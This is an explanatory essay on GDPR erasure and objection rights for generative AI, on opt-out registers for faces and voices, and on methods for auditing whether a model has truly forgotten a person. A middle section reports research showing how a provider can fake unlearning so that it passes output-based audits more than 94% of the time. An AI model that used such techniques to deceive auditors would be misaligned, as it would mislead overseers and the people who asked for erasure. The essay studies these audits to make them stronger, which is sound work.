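Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if a company no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. This right has an exception for freedom of expression and information. Article 21 lets people object when a company uses their data for its own legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

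Complete erasure can make an objection impossible to honour. If a company deletes every page about a man from its training data and keeps no record of his name or objection, it will collect the same pages again when it crawls the web for its next model. Marketing firms had this problem long before generative AI, since a firm that deletes someone's address may buy it again in the next mailing list. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, therefore advises them to keep a suppression list with just enough information about each person to respect their objection, which for marketing can be an email address alone.

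A register that recognises faces needs much more sensitive information than one that matches names. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A service that uses a face embedding to recognise an objector is using biometric data for this purpose. A name isn't biometric data, and a photo usually isn't either until someone processes it to identify the person in it.

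The objector can consent to this, but consent is harder to get from everyone else, because the service must compute an embedding of every uploaded face to check it against the register. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives a similar example in its guidelines on video surveillance, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the Board considers the system unlawful unless the other guests whose faces it scans have agreed too. A register of objectors would work in much the same way. A user could perhaps consent for their own face, but not for a friend in the same photo. The law also has an exception for substantial public interest, but a company can't invoke it without a basis in EU or national law.

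In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data can itself contain personal data, so it isn't always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could, by means they are reasonably likely to use, extract data about the people it was trained on or obtain such data through queries. The opinion gives a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of one that isn't anonymous. ChatGPT's name filter would have done little to meet the anonymity test, since developers could still ask about Hood through the API.

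Under the opinion, when a company relies on its legitimate interests to justify using personal data, regulators can consider measures such as output filters and techniques that remove or suppress personal data after training. An opt-out register may therefore strengthen a company's case for running a model, but someone who asked for erasure can still argue that the company hasn't erased anything.

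In the United States, the rules vary by state. Illinois generally requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face. In Meta's *AI Disclosures*, users who create images of themselves waive claims under that law and a similar one in Texas, and promise that the photos they supply show nobody else. If a user supplies a photo of someone else anyway, that person has not agreed to the waiver.

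### What a register protects, and what it puts at risk

A service can block the most harmful images without a register. OpenAI's 2025 rules sought to prevent sexual deepfakes of anyone, and such a rule also protects people who have never heard of an opt-out list. For images, a register mainly blocks pictures the service would otherwise allow, such as a politician in a satirical scene or a private citizen in an invented but inoffensive one. These are also the pictures that other people have the best claim to make.

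The argument for a register is stronger for voices. A scammer who clones a young woman's voice may have it say only that she has had an accident and needs money. No rule about content can reliably distinguish this from a line in a radio play, so the service has to identify whose voice it is. A service that can recognise her voice could also detect that several accounts had uploaded recordings of her in one week, and warn her. It couldn't do this if the company had deleted everything about her. A register also carries over when the company replaces the model, unlike an edit to one model's weights.

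Keeping the register creates a new target for thieves, however. It would list people who have a particular reason not to be found, perhaps including victims of stalking, and Arc2Face could draw their faces from any stored embeddings. Names can also get out without a theft, as when ChatGPT's users worked out several of its blocked names within days by typing in names and seeing which caused an error. Newspapers around the world then published those names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports users' warnings that trying to remove a name can draw attention to it.

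People could also use a register to silence others. A minister could register to stop cartoons, or a company director to stop a chatbot from discussing a fraud conviction. A block can also be broader than the complaint that prompted it. King's estate complained about disrespectful videos, and OpenAI paused all depictions of him, including any that a history teacher might have wanted. One compromise is to give private individuals full protection and public figures protection only from realistic fakes, but someone then has to decide who is a public figure, a judgment that Jang said OpenAI wanted to avoid. The operator also has to check that each request comes from the person named or someone entitled to act for them, because users could otherwise register their rivals.

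Even a well-run register works only where the operator applies it. ChatGPT's name filter did not cover OpenAI's own API, and a downloaded model comes with no register. People who build model variants that depict real individuals, like those Hawkins and colleagues counted, have little reason to add one. A register on a large service could still stop someone who would make a fake on impulse but wouldn't bother to install a model.

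## Checking that a person is gone without exposing them

Suppose a company tells a woman that its model can no longer depict her. She can ask the model about herself, but a filter, a trained refusal and a real deletion may all look the same to her. The company can see much more, but it has an interest in reporting success. An outside auditor might be more credible, but it would need some of the information about her that she wants fewer people to have.

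### Who can check what

The woman has her own photos, recordings and knowledge of her life, plus whatever the public version of the model returns. *TAPE* (Wang, Liu and Tian, 2025) describes a check designed for someone in this position. She queries the model with her own samples before and after the company removes them, then subtracts one set of outputs from the other. She trains a second network to reconstruct samples from differences of this kind, and applies it to the real difference. The closer the reconstruction is to her own samples, the more information about them the update removed. If the company changed nothing, the difference is zero and the network has nothing to reconstruct from.

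This check relies on a leak, since anyone else who had saved the outputs of both versions could in principle use the same difference to learn about her. It is also hard to carry out, because she needs outputs from before the removal, and the formula in *TAPE* for creating practice examples uses the trained model's gradients, which users of a commercial chatbot can't normally see.

Her result can also go out of date. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) imagine Bob, who tries an early version of a model, finds that it doesn't repeat his personal information, and so doesn't ask for deletion. The company then processes other people's deletion requests and publishes the weights of the final model, which does repeat his information. Earlier research they cite offers some evidence for this concern. When researchers deleted the training examples that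 were easiest to detect in a model, other examples became easier to detect.

The provider has the training data and the model from before and after the change, so it can run almost any test. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that the provider can also choose which results to show. This is a concern because research they cite found that the same model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another.

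An outside auditor has only what the provider and the person hand over. With access to the public model alone, the auditor can do little more than the person can, but with the versions from before and after the removal, the auditor can look for changes inside the model.

### A test for absence needs something to look for

An auditor can't list the people missing from a model by inspecting it. To check whether an image model still draws a particular woman, the auditor needs a photo of her face to compare with the model's images. Checking a voice model requires a recording of her voice, and checking a language model requires her name and enough facts about her to recognise a correct answer.

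Losing the original training data doesn't remove the need for samples of the person. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) describes a method for that situation that still takes a "support set" of samples associated with the people to be forgotten.

An auditor can use public photos and interviews to check that an actor is gone from a model. A private individual may have to give a stranger her medical history to confirm that a company no longer has it. A few facts may not be enough for the check, because a model's output can identify a person in several ways.

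In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that take both pictures and text. They trained the models on 60 synthetic people, each with 24 images and a set of personal records, and then tried to remove five of the people. To test the models, they asked for a fact about a person, whom a fact or picture belonged to, and whether two items concerned the same person. They also used tests that combined clues such as family relationships.

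In one 4-billion-parameter model, an unlearning method lowered accuracy on direct questions about the five from 98.6% to 44.8%, while accuracy for retained people stayed at 93.7%. But on questions that combined clues, accuracy for the removed people went from 71.1% to 75.6%. There seem to have been only 45 of these questions, so the increase amounts to two more correct answers, but there was clearly no decrease. The original model, which had not been trained on these people, scored 24.4% on the same questions. An auditor who checked only the direct questions would have missed most of the information that remained.

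Some audits also need information about other people, because the auditor has to show that the change affected the target more than it affected everyone else. The auditor could delete this material afterwards, but would need it again when the company released its next model. The safest option is probably for the target to keep her own samples and supply them for each audit.

### Passing the test without changing the model

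Behavioural tests assume that a model's answers reflect what has happened inside it. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a dishonest provider can break this assumption. They faked unlearning in two ways on image classifiers, including one that names the person in a face photo.

If the request covers everything about a person, the provider freezes every layer of the network except the last, including the layers that recognise the face. It then retrains the last layer, which turns the activations into a probability for each name, to give nearly random answers for the target's photos.

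If the request covers only certain photos, the provider leaves the model unchanged and uses a small register of those photos to deceive the auditor rather than to protect anyone. When someone submits a photo on the register, the system returns the answer the model gave for another photo of the same person that was not in its training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested these fakes against three checks that use only the model's outputs: accuracy, *TAPE*, and membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to estimate whether an example was in its training data. The table shows how often the fakes passed each check for the face classifier.

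| Check | Fake removal of a whole person accepted (%) | Fake removal of selected photos accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Membership inference | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| *TAPE* | 96.8 | 98.0 |

The averages across this set and two sets of ordinary objects were 97.0% and 97.7%. The fake that uses a list recognises only the exact photos on that list, so an auditor might have caught it by cropping or brightening them. The retrained last layer would be harder to catch this way, because it responds to the person's face in general.

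### Checking the activations

Zhou and colleagues propose representation unlearning verification (RUV), which compares activations in the original and the supposedly unlearned model. The auditor runs the target's photos through both models and measures four kinds of change:

1. whether different units respond most strongly to the photo
2. how far the activation as a whole has turned, measured by cosine similarity
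3. whether the photo's nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of reference photos, are still the same
4. whether the photo has become less similar to reference photos with the same label, relative to what is normal in that model.

The nearest-neighbour score is 1 minus the fraction of all neighbours found in either model that appear in both. If a photo has ten neighbours in each model and four are the same, there are 16 distinct neighbours, so the score is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

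Any retraining changes activations a little, so the auditor makes the same measurements on photos that the provider was supposed to keep, and takes the difference between the two averages. It then shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. RUV accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures show a clear effect for the target, so it compares the second-largest effect with the second-largest effects from the shuffled data. If the four effects are 6, 3, 1 and 0.5, it uses 3.

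RUV judged real unlearning correctly in 98.9% of cases when the request covered a whole class or person, and in 94.9% when it covered selected photos. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of faked unlearning, respectively. In a test on everyday objects, accuracy for whole classes fell from 99.1% to 84.2% when Zhou and colleagues left out the comparison with retained photos.

Passing RUV doesn't prove that the provider removed every image it claimed to. RUV still accepted the claim 84.2% of the time when the provider had removed only three quarters of the images in a class, and 6.8% of the time when it had removed one quarter.

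The method is also untested on generative models, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work. A classifier gives one answer per photo, while an image generator can produce a person's likeness from a name, a description or a reference sample, and its activations change at every step of generation. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the auditor's software accurately reads the submitted model's activations, and they don't address whether the company deploys that same model to the public.

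RUV would presumably reject an honest company that used a filter or steered the model while it ran, since neither method changes the model's weights. A company could therefore fail this audit and still protect someone who only wants to prevent deepfakes.

### Testing a method before anyone relies on it

Another approach is to audit the unlearning algorithm instead of one company's use of it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, start from a definition of certified unlearning. In its simplest form, the definition requires, for every set S of possible models,

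Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in S]

and the same with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from training without the deleted data. At ε = 0 the two are statistically identical. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 11% likelier with one than with the other, while at ε = 5 it can be 148 times likelier.

The audit produces a lower bound on ε:

1. Divide the data that might be deleted into batches, and choose half of them at random.
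2. Train a model on the chosen batches and the retained data, then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Guess from the finished model which batches it had once learned, skipping the uncertain ones.
4. Repeat, and work out how large ε must be to explain the number of correct guesses.

If unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor could only guess at random. The bounds were near zero for an algorithm called model clipping, which has a mathematical guarantee. On a standard set of small images, common methods without such a guarantee did far worse. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues deleted images at random, the bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for further training on the retained data. The worst bound, 142.5, came from a method whose guarantee holds only for convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have.

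Their other experiment is closer to removing a person. They trained a small language model on the lines of 300 Shakespeare characters and unlearned 33 of them. Further training on the other characters gave a bound of 16.1, but gradient ascent gave only 0.17. A method that looks terrible on images can therefore look nearly perfect on text.

The audit can expose a bad algorithm but can't establish that an algorithm is good, because a low bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. For model clipping, the audit's bound was near zero even when the guarantee was as weak as ε = 100,000. In two simpler settings, the audit gave bounds of at most about 1.5 for algorithms with a guarantee of ε = 5.

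The audit also takes a lot of computation. It required 50 practice runs and 10 test runs of training and unlearning for each method without a guarantee, and nobody will do that with a large commercial model for one request. A regulator could use such an audit on small models to rule out bad algorithms, but the woman would still need evidence that the company had applied a good algorithm to her data.

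### When proof of deletion reveals the request

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a kind of evidence that the provider can compute for each request to a language model. It compares how likely the original and unlearned models are to give the same answer. For each token y_t of an answer to question x, the gap is

g_t = log p₀(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log p_u(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

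where p₀ is the original model's probability and p_u is the unlearned model's. The gap statistic G is the average of g_t over the answer. Suppose the answer is a home town of two tokens. The original model gives the first token a probability of 0.8 and the unlearned model gives it 0.002, so the gap is log 400, or about 6. If both models give the second token 0.9, its gap is 0 and G is 3.

A deletion is auditable if G is reliably higher for answers about the removed person than for answers about retained people. Tiwary and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer about a removed person has a higher G than one about a retained person. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

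A model that has changed a lot on questions about one person may also answer those questions strangely. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, similarly point out that in ordinary databases, information can leak from what remains after a deletion and from the pattern of the deletion itself. For language models, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, identified forgotten entities from the models' refusals alone. Someone hiding from a stalker might not want the stalker to know that she had even asked a company to remove her.

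Tiwary and colleagues therefore judge unlearning by four criteria:

- **Auditability:** the provider can separate removed people from retained people by the gap.
- **Leakage:** an outsider who sees only the text can't distinguish answers about removed people from answers about invented people the model has never encountered. The test looks for refusals and repetitive text.
- **Forgetting:** the informative words of the correct answer no longer appear in the response.
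- **Retention:** those words still appear when the question is about someone else.

They tested eleven methods on TOFU's invented authors, and none met all four criteria:

| Methods | Auditable | Hides the request | Forgets | Retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | yes | yes |
| NPO, PDU, UNDIAL | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GradDiff, RMU, WGA | yes | no | yes | no |
| SimNPO | yes | partly | partly | no |
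| GradAscent, SatImp | no | partly | no | no |
| CEU | no | yes | no | no |

The conflict is clearest with DPO, which trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know" for the removed authors. This works well and is easy to audit, but an outsider can notice the unusual refusals.

These results come from removing 20 authors at once, and the conflict may be milder for a single request. When Tiwary and colleagues removed only two authors from the 3-billion-parameter model, SatImp came close to meeting all four requirements. It scored 1.00 for auditability, 0.95 for leakage, 0.97 for forgetting and 0.86 for retention, where 1 is best.

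### Widening the gap, then hiding it

Their remedy has two stages. GapWiden gives further training to models whose gap is too small to audit. With the settings they used, it minimises

L = E_removed[max(0, 6 − G)] + E_retained[smooth(g_t)]

where "smooth" is a penalty that grows as a token's gap moves away from zero. An answer about a removed person with a gap of 2 adds 4 to the loss, and one with a gap of 6 or more adds nothing. A gap of 6 means that the original model finds each token of the answer about 400 times likelier, on a geometric average.

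GapWiden made CEU, GradAscent and SatImp auditable, but it also made the removals easier to detect from outside. Tiwary and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage, defined as the distance of the leakage AUROC from 0.5. The advantage tripled to 0.30 for GradAscent and rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for CEU.

The nearly perfect audit scores need careful interpretation, because GapWiden trains the model on the same quantity that the audit measures. The scores show that the training worked on the listed answers, but the model could still hold the same facts in another form. The gap also measures behaviour, so it is open to the objection that Zhou and colleagues raise against other output tests.

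GapVeil, the second stage, hides the change from users:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the draft's gap using both models. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
3. If not, the system bans the draft's informative words and has the original model try again, up to three times.
4. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

In the home-town example, the system would reject the true town because only the original model assigns it a high probability. It would accept a town to which both models assign about the same probability. The last step can still let a forbidden answer through.

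In an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 authors removed, the full procedure raised the eleven methods' average scores from 0.63 to 0.96 for retention, from 0.75 to 0.99 for leakage, and from 0.90 to 0.93 for forgetting. Retention improved so much because the original, undamaged model now writes the answers.

Results for real people were weaker. With 20 celebrities from RWKU, retention rose from 0.60 to 0.69 but forgetting fell from 0.85 to 0.81, so nearly a fifth of the informative words in the correct answers still appeared. On a set of news articles, retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues explain that the removed and retained articles shared many names and phrases, so the system rejected legitimate answers. The same could happen with two actors who made the same films.

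The main drawback is that the person's data stays in the system. The original model generates every answer, and the unlearned model is used only to detect what the system should reject. The evidence of deletion therefore applies to a model that produces none of the answers. An auditor could check the unlearned model's activations, find a real change and approve the model, while the service still drew on everything the original model had learned about the person.

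Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights might use the widened gap to extract the data people had asked to delete. They assume the company keeps its weights secret, and say that releasing models treated this way would carry severe privacy risks.

GapVeil can also replace the truth with something false. The original model correctly described Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's invented authors, as a faculty member at the University of Karachi. With GapVeil, the answer was that she was "not tied to any educational institution". In another example, the model trained with DPO alone declined to name an author's literary award, but adding GapVeil produced the wrong award. The forgetting score counts both false answers as successes.

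### Looking like a stranger

To keep a removal secret, the model has to treat the target as it treats someone it has never heard of. Refusing every question about her doesn't achieve this unless the model also refuses questions about strangers. The comparison with invented authors is therefore a good one, but the leakage score counts every AUROC below 0.5 as perfect, even though an attacker could reverse the guess.

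After GapVeil, the attacker's advantage was still between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods, although their leakage scores were at or near 1. The most likely explanation is that answers about removed authors had become less odd than answers about strangers, so an attacker could look for people whose answers seemed unusually normal.

An edit can also suppress a fact too strongly. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026), which studies deletion from an assistant's memory, describes edited models that stop giving the deleted answer but assign it a different probability from a model that never stored it. This difference can reveal the answer even when the edited model's probability is the lower of the two. Suppose a model gives London as a stranger's home town a tenth of the time. If it never gives London for one woman, that suggests she comes from there. The edit should therefore aim for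 the probability for a stranger rather than zero.

Che and Li found that Gemma 2 usually answers questions about unfamiliar people instead of declining. If a model does this, making it treat the target as unfamiliar lets it invent facts about her too. A developer would therefore need to train the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people before it could safely be made to treat the target as one.

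This could work for a private individual whom few people have asked about, but not for a film star, because users expect the model to answer questions about him and will notice when it doesn't. Saved copies of old answers and mentions in other people's biographies can also reveal a removal.

Systems that copy a reference sample have the opposite problem. They can normally copy a stranger's voice, so a protected person stands out when the system refuses to copy hers. The operator could hide her by also refusing some people who never asked for protection. If a service has a million users, protects 1,000 of them and refuses 1% of the rest, it turns away 9,990 others, and a refused user has about a one in eleven chance of being protected. The service would have to refuse the same people every time, or repeated attempts would show who is protected.
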